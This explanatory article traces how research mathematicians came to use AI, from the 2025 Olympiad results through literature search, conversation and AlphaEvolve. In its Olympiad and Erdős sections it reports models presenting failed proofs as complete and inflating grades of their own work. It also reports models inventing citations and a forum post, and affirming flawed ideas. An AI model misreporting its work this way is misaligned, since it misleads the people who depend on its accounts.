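# From error-prone tool to research aid: how mathematicians' view of AI changed, as Quanta Magazine reported it in April 2026

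## What did Quanta report in April 2026, and what is needed to follow it?

On 13 April 2026, Quanta Magazine published *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a feature article by the science journalist Konstantin Kakaes about a change of view among research mathematicians. Some of them had dismissed artificial intelligence (AI) as too error-prone to be useful. After several AI models solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students, some of the doubters began to try such models. According to Kakaes, these early adopters found that AI could help them discover and prove new results in mathematics.

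The article's title is stronger than its text. Kakaes wrote that no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough", and that some were on a par with discoveries in professional mathematical journals. That is a meaningful standard, but a great many papers meet it every year. Much of the gain he described was in speed, with mathematicians doing in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months. The article gives no figures for how many mathematicians changed their minds about AI, or how many tried it and gave up.

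The remark about breakthroughs was soon out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a survey from Stanford's mathematics department, lists the main AI results up to November 2026. They include the disproof in May of a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős and a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The feature describes an earlier stage, when the results were modest and mathematicians were surprised that AI helped at all.

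Kakaes studied physics at Harvard and was once The Economist's bureau chief in Mexico City, according to The American Prospect's author page, *Konstantin Kakaes*. He reported the feature between the autumn of 2025 and the first months of 2026. In September 2026, when he launched a weekly column on mathematics and AI for Quanta, he recalled his doubts about AI's impact when he began. "In all candor, I expected that impact to be limited," he wrote in *Transformation*. He expected AI to have a few interesting niche uses. He knew that AI systems make things up, had found them unreliable in his own limited use, and had learned from long experience to be wary of the technology industry's publicity. By the end of his reporting, he had concluded that fundamental change had not yet come to mathematics but was on its way. He wrote this recollection after a summer of much larger AI results, and the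 story of a sceptic won over is appealing, so he may have overstated his early doubts. Still, the limits he included in the April article are what one would expect from a reporter who started out doubtful.

The Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and the basic sciences, launched Quanta in 2012 and funds it. According to Quanta Magazine's *About Quanta*, the magazine is editorially independent, its staff decide what to cover, and researchers with Simons grants get no preference. Nobody outside the news team reviews an article before publication. Journalists therefore fact-checked the feature, but mathematicians did not review it, so anyone who wants to judge the mathematics has to read the papers behind it.

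### Proofs, conjectures, open problems and preprints

A proof is a logical argument that settles whether a statement is true. It starts from axioms, which are assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof, and usually uses lemmas, smaller statements that need their own proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the axioms to a foundation and the lemmas to bricks.

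The statement that two odd numbers always add up to an even number can be proved in a few lines. An odd number is one more than an even number, so any two have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which no amount of testing on a computer could do.

Research proofs run from a few pages to hundreds, and they leave out steps that a specialist can fill in. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) gives a practical definition of a proof as "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". A doubtful reader can ask why any step holds, and in principle the author can keep adding detail until only axioms and rules of logic remain. A formal proof is written out to that level of detail, in a language such as Lean that a computer can check.

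The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee, who describes a conjecture as a statement that some mathematicians believe but nobody has managed to prove or disprove. Lee's example was the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939. It is, roughly, the claim that a certain type of function can always be reversed. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a function of this type that cannot be reversed, found with the company's model Claude. This one counterexample disproves the conjecture, whereas a proof would have had to cover every such function. Liu points out that the counterexample needs at least three dimensions, and that the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open.

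An open problem is a mathematical question to which no one has published a correct answer. Most open problems are small, and perhaps only a handful of specialists have ever thought about them. A problem can also look open when it is not. According to Liu, number 397 on the standard list of Erdős's hundreds of questions was thought to be unsolved until people noticed that it had appeared in a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. To judge the significance of a report that AI has "solved an open problem", a reader therefore needs to know who had tried the problem before.

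Mathematicians usually announce a result in a preprint, a paper that they post online before a journal has accepted it. Before accepting a paper, a journal sends it to referees, other specialists who read it for errors. Several of the results in the feature were still in preprints when Kakaes wrote about them. Refereed papers are more reliable than preprints, but by less than this process suggests. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is prominent.

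### Why one false step ruins a proof

A single bad step can let an argument "prove" something false, as an old trick shows. If a and b are equal numbers other than zero, then a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides and factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling the (a − b) on each side leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. Every step is sound except the cancelling, which divides by zero because a − b = 0.

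Such a step is much harder to see in a long paper. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, notes that in analytic number theory, a single wrong minus sign deep inside a technical argument can invalidate the main result. He also considers an AI system that gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time. If the proof needs 1,000 steps in a row, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To have an even chance of getting the whole proof right, the system would need to be right about 99.93% of the time at each step.

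The calculation makes errors look more damaging than they are in practice, because it leaves out the possibility of fixing them. Human proofs contain mistakes too, and many are harmless, such as a skipped step that is easy to supply or an overlooked special case that the same method can handle. Klowden and Tao add that when a proof has a clear strategy, a local error is more likely to be repairable without abandoning that strategy. Still, a proof with an error does not establish its result as it stands, and someone has to find the error before anyone can build on the result.

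### Large language models and hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Kontorovich illustrates this with a sentence from a Harry Potter novel that breaks off after "how to", when Harry is hunting for magical objects he must destroy. The model might give "destroy" 20%, "find" 7% and "sandwich" 0.003%. The chatbot picks one token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that means stop.

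Because the training text includes many proofs, the likely next line of an argument is often correct. But nothing in the basic loop checks a sentence against the facts. Developers have since added the ability to search the web, run programs, and submit work to a second copy of the model for criticism. These additions catch many errors, but not all.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by an LLM that is false or invented. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, compares the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question instead of admitting uncertainty. The paper argues that developers cause hallucinations by the way they train and grade their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of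 a point on average. Admitting uncertainty earns nothing, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess.

In mathematics, the invention often concerns sources. A model may cite a theorem by number from a paper that contains no such theorem, and rest its whole argument on that citation. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs with several AI agents, reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models had some fault of this kind when no separate program checked them. The other common form is a false or unsupported step in an argument that otherwise reads well. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audited eight failed AI proofs and traced every failure to what it calls premise smuggling, which means relying on an assumption without justifying it. Eight proofs are too few to show how common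 the fault is in general.

These errors are harder to spot than a human beginner's. Experienced mathematicians often sense that a paper is wrong before finding the mistake, because people who make basic errors tend to write badly in other ways. Klowden and Tao call this the smell test. LLM output tends to pass it because training pushes the text to look as much like a correct proof as possible, even when it contains a claim as absurd as "all odd numbers are prime".

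### Olympiad problems and research problems

The Olympiad result made mathematicians pay attention, but it was weak evidence that AI could do research. The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers. Contestants know that each problem has a solution, that it uses only tools from a fixed syllabus, and that a talented teenager can find it within a few hours. They can also practise on decades of past problems.

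None of this holds in research. A mathematician who takes up an open problem does not know whether the statement is true, or whether any existing method can settle it. The problem may not even have an answer. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. Liu adds that a technique that worked on one research problem often fails on the next, and that people spend months or years on a problem where a wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it. There is also less to learn from, because papers record the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts and hunches that led to it.

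*Riemann-Bench* (2026), a test of 25 problems from mathematicians' own research, illustrates the difference in scale. The problems routinely took their authors weeks to solve. Even these are tamer than most research, because each has a definite, known answer.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call contest questions "an artificial domain" and argue that most of the important work in research is figuring out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can answer it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about such spaces and Richard Hamilton had invented a process for smoothing them out.

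Research problems and contest problems overlap. A large research project breaks down into lemmas, and a lemma with a precise statement and a five-page proof is somewhat like a very hard contest problem. Such lemmas are a natural place for AI to start being useful, well before it can plan a whole project.

### Five kinds of use

The uses of AI that Kakaes came across fall into five kinds, though he did not number them. The kinds differ in what the AI produces and in how a mathematician checks whether it is any good.

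- Finding literature: an LLM looks for earlier papers and theorems by meaning, where an ordinary search engine matches words, and the mathematician then reads the paper to see if the result is really there.
- Searching for constructions: an AI system proposes explicit mathematical objects, such as graphs or arrangements of points, and a fixed program called an evaluator scores each one and throws out the bad ones.
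- Talking through ideas: a mathematician discusses a problem with a chatbot at length, keeps the suggestions that hold up and ignores the rest.
- Drafting proofs: an LLM writes all or part of an argument, which mathematicians then check line by line.
- Checking proofs formally: AI translates ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step of the logic.

Two of these were already routine by February 2026, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, eleven mathematicians who took no money from AI companies for their project. They noted in passing that their colleagues were using AI for literature searches and to "bounce ideas", as well as to write code and look for errors in manuscripts. They considered it unsettled whether AI could answer research-level questions without an expert to steer it.

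## Why had AI been dismissed as too error-prone, and what changed in 2025?

People were using AI on mathematical problems well before 2025, but few mathematicians took much notice. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that the company has worked on such problems since 2018. François Charton, now at the startup Axiom Math, began in 2019. At first Charton and a handful of others gave their programs problems with known answers, to see whether the methods worked. By 2024 they were trying new problems, choosing ones with plenty of data that required finding an object whose quality a computer could measure.

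One such problem asks how many points of a square grid you can pick without any three forming an isosceles triangle, one with two equal sides. On a two-by-two grid of points the answer is two, because any three of the four points form such a triangle. On large grids the best answer is hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed arrangement by measuring distances. A program that is usually wrong can still help, since its failures waste only computing time. But Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician who has used AI for years, told the magazine that the older methods took "real engineering effort" and were extremely difficult for a mathematician with no background in machine learning.

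DeepMind also worked on proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. Students have nine hours to solve the problems. Most mathematicians, however, knew AI as a chatbot that would answer any question in plain English, and the chatbots' errors put them off.

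### Confident errors and the 2025 US Olympiad

Emily Riehl, a category theorist at Johns Hopkins University, described asking chatbots whether technical conjectures were true in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Their arguments were clear, and tended to be right on standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked wrongly applied a fact about ordinary categories, a kind of abstract structure, to certain infinite-dimensional ones. Specialists know that the fact doesn't hold there, but a mathematician from a neighbouring field might well have believed the answer.

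Most public tests did not reveal this weakness because they graded only the final answer. By early 2025 the leading models rivalled top human contestants on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models could also write proofs, which all six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad require. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could get into any training data.

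Problem 5 shows the gap between finding an answer and proving it. Each number in row n of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k, and the sum of the results is divided by n + 1. The task is to find every k for which this gives a whole number for all n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so for n = 2 the result is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 6 for k = 4. This pattern suggests that k must be even, and the correct answer is indeed all even numbers. A test that marked only answers would give full credit for this guess. But the calculation covers only n = 2, and the hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points on this problem.

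Each of 11 models tried each problem four times. The four judges had all been on their countries' Olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each problem, giving partial credit under a scheme the team had written in advance. The best total was 12.6 out of 42, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in late May. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 averaged 9.1 and o4-mini averaged 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and their 168 attempts included one perfect solution. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

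The models' false claims of success were arguably worse than their low scores. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their work as a complete solution. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at problem 2. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent sources when it was stuck, and all four of its attempts at problem 6 cited works that the judges could not find. Grading by a model was also unreliable. Even with the marking scheme and a correct solution to compare against, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

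The test had only six problems, so the team could not reliably rank the models within the top four or the bottom seven. Solutions from the later models, including all of the top four, were also not fully anonymous. Neither weakness is enough to explain scores this low.

Some mathematicians were nevertheless changing their minds that spring. Scientific American reported on a private weekend meeting in Berkeley where 30 prominent mathematicians set problems for a chatbot built on o4-mini. They were stunned that it could answer some very hard ones. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, a leader of the meeting, said some colleagues thought such models were "approaching mathematical genius". Yet o4-mini earned less than a fifth of the marks on the US Olympiad. Probably it could often reach a correct answer but could not write a proof that markers would accept.

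### Five problems out of six

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental LLM had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal.

Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result in an online thread, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Wei wrote that the model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists to mark the proofs, which it posted online. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu explained that the team had extended the model's thinking time to hours, with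 surprising gains. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the model, although it did not attempt problem 6. Wei took this omission as an early sign that a model could identify problems it could not solve, whereas models had bluffed in the spring.

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. The model also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that the team had given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. They wrote that Olympiad coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. According to the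 announcement, the Olympiad had checked the answers but had not validated the system that produced them.

Two other companies worked in Lean. Riehl reported that the startup Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems, and that ByteDance solved four. Both needed days, and someone had to rewrite the questions to suit the models.

Publicly available models did far worse. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) describes the MathArena project's independent test of these models on the same problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

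### What the objectors got right

In a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the Olympiad's own graders called claims of "officially graded" solutions "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from marking that all the contest's officials have endorsed. The grader wanted an outside arbiter to set and publish the test conditions. The grader also complained that one company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and that employees of another had brought laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

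Dolinar's endorsement suggests that Google's marking had more official standing than the grader said. The dispute matters less because both laboratories published their proofs for anyone to read. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the five solutions free of logical gaps.

It was harder to know what had gone into producing the proofs. Riehl noted that developers often have a model write many solutions and submit the one it rates best. This is like several students working separately and handing in only the strongest paper. In a post that July, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a system gets and on how people report the results. Dolinar said the Olympiad could not verify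 how much computing the companies had used, whether humans had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Other researchers soon showed that the result could be reproduced. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang put publicly available models through repeated rounds of checking and correction. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline reached gold-medal level on the same problems. Huang and Yang could see the problems while they built the pipeline, so their test was weaker than a live one, and it doesn't show how much computing OpenAI and Google had used. But it does show that the July scores can be explained without secret human help.

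The 2026 Olympiad came closer to what the grader had asked for. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit without human intervention, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. This is one company's account, and it leaves out how much computing the models used.

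Epoch AI raised a different objection, that the 2025 problems happened to be a poor test. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the models solved. He rated problem 6 at 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. With no problem rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not separate a slightly better model from a much better one. Google had already reported in May that Deep Think had solved a US Olympiad problem rated 30. Even on the easiest question, both models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen covers in one sentence, by removing a line along one side of a triangle. Each model had a single submission and got five whole proofs right, so Epoch AI concluded that the real progress was in reliability, which was what mattered to mathematicians who had given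 up on AI because of its errors.

The last objection was that winning a gold medal is far from doing research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he allowed that the obstacles might fall soon. According to Liu's survey, the proof came in November 2026. Only research results could settle the matter, as AI's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture did in May 2026. The uses that first won over doubters were much more modest.

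### Forgotten papers and the "solved" Erdős problems

Searching the literature was an easy use for a sceptic to accept, since it does not require the AI to prove anything. Igor Pak of UCLA, who doubts that AI will make any progress on the very hardest problems, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references". It finds connections that Google Scholar misses, since two papers can state the same fact in different words, for example when one is about codes and the other about networks. An invented reference can ruin a proof, but in a search it only wastes the time a mathematician takes to find that the paper does not exist.

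By late 2025 such inventions were also becoming rarer. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, described his experience in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection by OpenAI researchers and outside scientists. He found that GPT-5 was significantly better than GPT-4 at locating results and that its references were rarely fictional. Even the fictional ones could be useful. When he asked for the source of one claim, GPT-5 Pro named a nonexistent paper and attributed it to someone who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it named a real paper but got the authors wrong. As far as he could tell, that paper contained exactly the result he wanted.

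The best-known searches concerned the problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing these on a website in 2023, partly because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. By August 2025 he had listed nearly 1,000, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). "Open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, according to The Decoder.

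One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on the list and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which found a paper with the solution. He then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Sawhney told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*) that they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

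Sellke's public post accurately described the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post.

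In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. According to Sawhney, however, the model's output had made clear from the start that it was pointing to a reference. It was Weil who falsely credited the model with the answers.

The search itself was a success. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved, by any means. In the roughly four months from October to February, AI tools helped move about 100 more, mostly through literature search, according to a count that Tao started. In one case, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without anyone realising it.

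People kept mistaking old results for new ones. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found entirely by an LLM. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had made this mistake.

Experts can make the same mistake, because a model may reproduce a published proof without citing the source. Some of the researchers behind the GPT-5 collection asked GPT-5 a question that had interested them for years. It concerns n points, with every pair joined by a line. A "check" is a chosen set of these lines, and a group of points fails the check if an odd number of the chosen lines run between its members. The question is how many checks are needed so that every group of two or more points fails at least one. For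 three points, one check containing all three lines is enough, because each pair of points has one line between them and the whole group has three, both odd numbers.

The researchers knew that about n checks would be enough. GPT-5 gave a series of faulty arguments that no smaller number could work, and invented a forum post in which one of the researchers had supposedly asked the question and received this answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. They then found a construction showing that this many is always enough, and believed they had solved a new problem. But Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the full answer almost three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was identical to his. After the researchers learned of Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro the same question, and it found the paper.

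### Johannes Schmitt and the good conversation partner

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich told Quanta Magazine that LLMs became useful during 2025 because they had become good conversation partners, "not because they would give you the full answer". They still made lots of mistakes. Many researchers, he said, decide that everything the model says is slightly wrong and stop talking to it. Others, including Schmitt, put up with "the pain of talking to this bullshitting model", throw away the bad ideas and keep the good ones. He also found the errors strange, because no one with mathematical training would make so many basic mistakes and still come up with subtle, original and correct ideas.

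Schmitt (2025), in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves*, published an AI-assisted theorem with a record of how he got it. The theorem concerns numbers from the geometry of curves. Each number depends on a list of whole numbers e₁, …, eₙ with a fixed total, and Schmitt asked which list gives the largest value. In the simplest case, the value is (n − 3)! divided by e₁! × … × eₙ!. For lists of six entries that add up to 3, the list 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, the list 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 3, and the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, so the most even list gives the largest value. The general case has no such formula, but a quick computer search suggested the same pattern.

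Schmitt submitted the question to IMProofBench, a project that tests AI models on research-level proofs. In several runs, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro proved the conjecture without human help. The proof changes only two entries at a time and keeps their sum fixed. As one entry grows and the other shrinks, the values form a sequence of positive numbers that reads the same in both directions. In the example above, sharing a total of 3 between two entries gives 1, 3, 3, 1. A known theorem in geometry also implies that the square of each value is at least the product of its two neighbours. Any sequence with these properties rises to the middle and then falls. So moving one unit from a larger entry to one smaller by at least two never lowers the value, and repeating this move leads to an evenly spread list.

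Other models proved only the simplest case or gave false counterexamples. At least one cited a 2018 article in the *Journal of Differential Geometry* that does not exist. Even the GPT-5 answer that Schmitt printed gave a wrong version of the simple formula in a side remark, and the newer GPT-5.1 failed in its only run. Schmitt had described this same mixture to Quanta.

Schmitt called the theorem "a neat little result" on the borderline of deserving publication. He also warned that both authors and AI companies have an incentive to overstate such results. IMProofBench received money from Google, but the paper lists too many failures to read as advertising.

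The models worked alone on Schmitt's problem, so his paper is better evidence about their errors than about conversation. Gowers's chapter has more evidence about conversation. He asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions had a property called compactness, and in 22 seconds it gave him a proof that used a lemma he had never heard of. He looked the lemma up, found it was real, and estimated that the answer had saved him one to three hours. One of his research students then noticed that he had asked about too strict a condition, so the proof did not help directly, but further exchanges took the project a significant step forward. On another problem he proposed several constructions, and GPT-5 Pro gave reasons within seconds why each one would fail. When he asked vaguer questions, it produced answers saying that his ideas worked, with details that did not stand up to scrutiny.

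Gowers concluded that LLMs were "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators". Although he was writing in a collection that promoted OpenAI's product, he stressed that each time the model had only saved him a little work that he could have done himself. Riehl's position is closer to his than her article's title suggests. She will never trust an LLM's proof that she cannot verify, and Gowers and Schmitt also checked the output they were given. The disagreement among mathematicians is over whether the checking is worth their time.

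### Better models and a different way of working

The models improved. The original DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 points on the 2025 US Olympiad, and the May version averaged 12.6 on the same problems under the same marking scheme. The May version came out after the problems were public, so its training data may have included solutions. OpenAI and Google tested their models on new problems in July, so that doubt does not apply to their results.

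How people used the models also mattered, and Huang and Yang give the clearest evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31% in MathArena's test but reached gold-medal level on the same problems in their pipeline. The checking and correction made the difference, as more attempts alone would probably not have closed the gap. MathArena had already let the model pick the best of 32 solutions each time. Mathematicians could also check and correct by hand, as Ernest Ryu of UCLA did that October when he kept the correct parts of ChatGPT's failed proofs and fed them back to it.

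A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how the two causes work together. Suppose a good suggestion saves a mathematician two hours, and checking any suggestion takes ten minutes. If one suggestion in 20 is good, the mathematician spends 200 minutes checking to save 120, and is right to give up. If one in five is good, 50 minutes of checking saves 120, so the model becomes worth using even though it is still wrong four times out of five.

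This may also be why colleagues with the same chatbot disagreed about it. A specialist can reject a bad idea in a minute, while someone from another field might need an afternoon. When a computer can do the checking, bad suggestions waste almost none of a mathematician's time, and one good idea in a thousand may be enough. A mathematician who had sensibly given up on an older model also had little reason to try again until something like the Olympiad result. As late as February 2026, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that people who had used only earlier models did not yet fully appreciate how useful the new ones were.

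## How can an AI that is often wrong find better mathematical constructions?

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is designed for problems whose answers a computer can check. Gemini, an LLM, writes programs that produce mathematical objects, and an evaluator scores each object.

In January 2025, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began working with the system alongside DeepMind mathematicians Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev. They tried it on a new problem every day or two for a few months, according to Quanta Magazine. That November, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) described the results on 67 problems, including the failures.

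In most of the problems, the goal is to find the best possible construction. For example, the kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as you can check with coins. In 11 dimensions nobody knows what it is. The best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593, which shows that the kissing number is at least 593 but doesn't rule out 594. Mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868. AlphaEvolve searches for constructions, so someone else has to prove that a construction is the best possible.

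### How AlphaEvolve works

Georgiev and colleagues explain the method with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The task is to join 50 vertices with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges.

The usual approach is to start with a random graph and make small changes, such as adding or removing an edge. The computer keeps a change if it raises the graph's score, which is the number of edges minus a penalty for any triangles or four-edge loops. This method, called hill-climbing, often gets stuck on a mediocre graph that no single change can improve.

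The best possible graph has 175 edges, and each vertex has seven neighbours. A short count shows why it cannot have more. Any vertex has seven neighbours, each of which has six other neighbours. Since the graph has no triangles or four-edge loops, these 42 vertices are all different from one another and from the first eight. That makes 1 + 7 + 42 = 50, which is every vertex in the graph. If each vertex had eight neighbours, the graph would need at least 65 vertices. An averaging argument extends the limit to graphs in which some vertices have more neighbours than others.

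AlphaEvolve makes its changes to programs that generate graphs, not to the graphs themselves:

1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs, an evaluator, and a prompt that describes the problem and may include advice.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs and gives them to the LLM, which writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the graph it produces.
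4. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

The LLM often writes a program that crashes or produces a graph full of triangles. Such a program gets a bad score, and the search doesn't build on it. The search can tolerate these failures because it needs only one attempt to succeed, whereas a proof needs every step to be right. If each attempt independently has a 1-in-500 chance of improving on the record, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

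Asking an LLM to rewrite a program takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph, so it needs some advantage to justify it. One is that many of the best mathematical objects, including the 175-edge graph, have a short description as code, while the countless mediocre graphs where hill-climbing gets stuck mostly do not. Searching among programs therefore favours objects with a simple structure.

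### Searching for one object or for a general pattern

When graphs can be scored quickly, an ordinary search can test millions of them in the time an LLM takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues therefore usually ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each program is a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. It can also start from the best object that earlier programs found. Programs that explore widely tend to do well at first and are later replaced by programs that make fine adjustments. The resulting chain of programs can be hard to understand, but mathematicians can still study the final object.

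In generalizer mode, the aim is a single program that works for every size n. The evaluator tests each program on many sizes and averages the scores. Georgiev and colleagues tried this on problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which OpenAI's and Google's models had failed to solve. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. A simple method uses 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, or 4,048 here. When n is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the best method uses n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112.

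AlphaEvolve could solve small grids by brute force, and the prompt encouraged the LLM to look for a pattern in the solutions. It found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. Results for other sizes were uneven, probably because the team had scored the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve could not prove that no one can use fewer tiles, which is the harder part of the problem.

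Showing AlphaEvolve fewer examples sometimes helped it generalize. When the team wanted a readable program that worked for many sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. A general program can also reveal something nobody asked for, as happened in October 2025 with structures called Bruhat intervals.

### Results on 67 problems

By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. The magazine wrote that the team had tried all 67 by late May 2025, but at least one experiment must have come later, because the Olympiad was in July.

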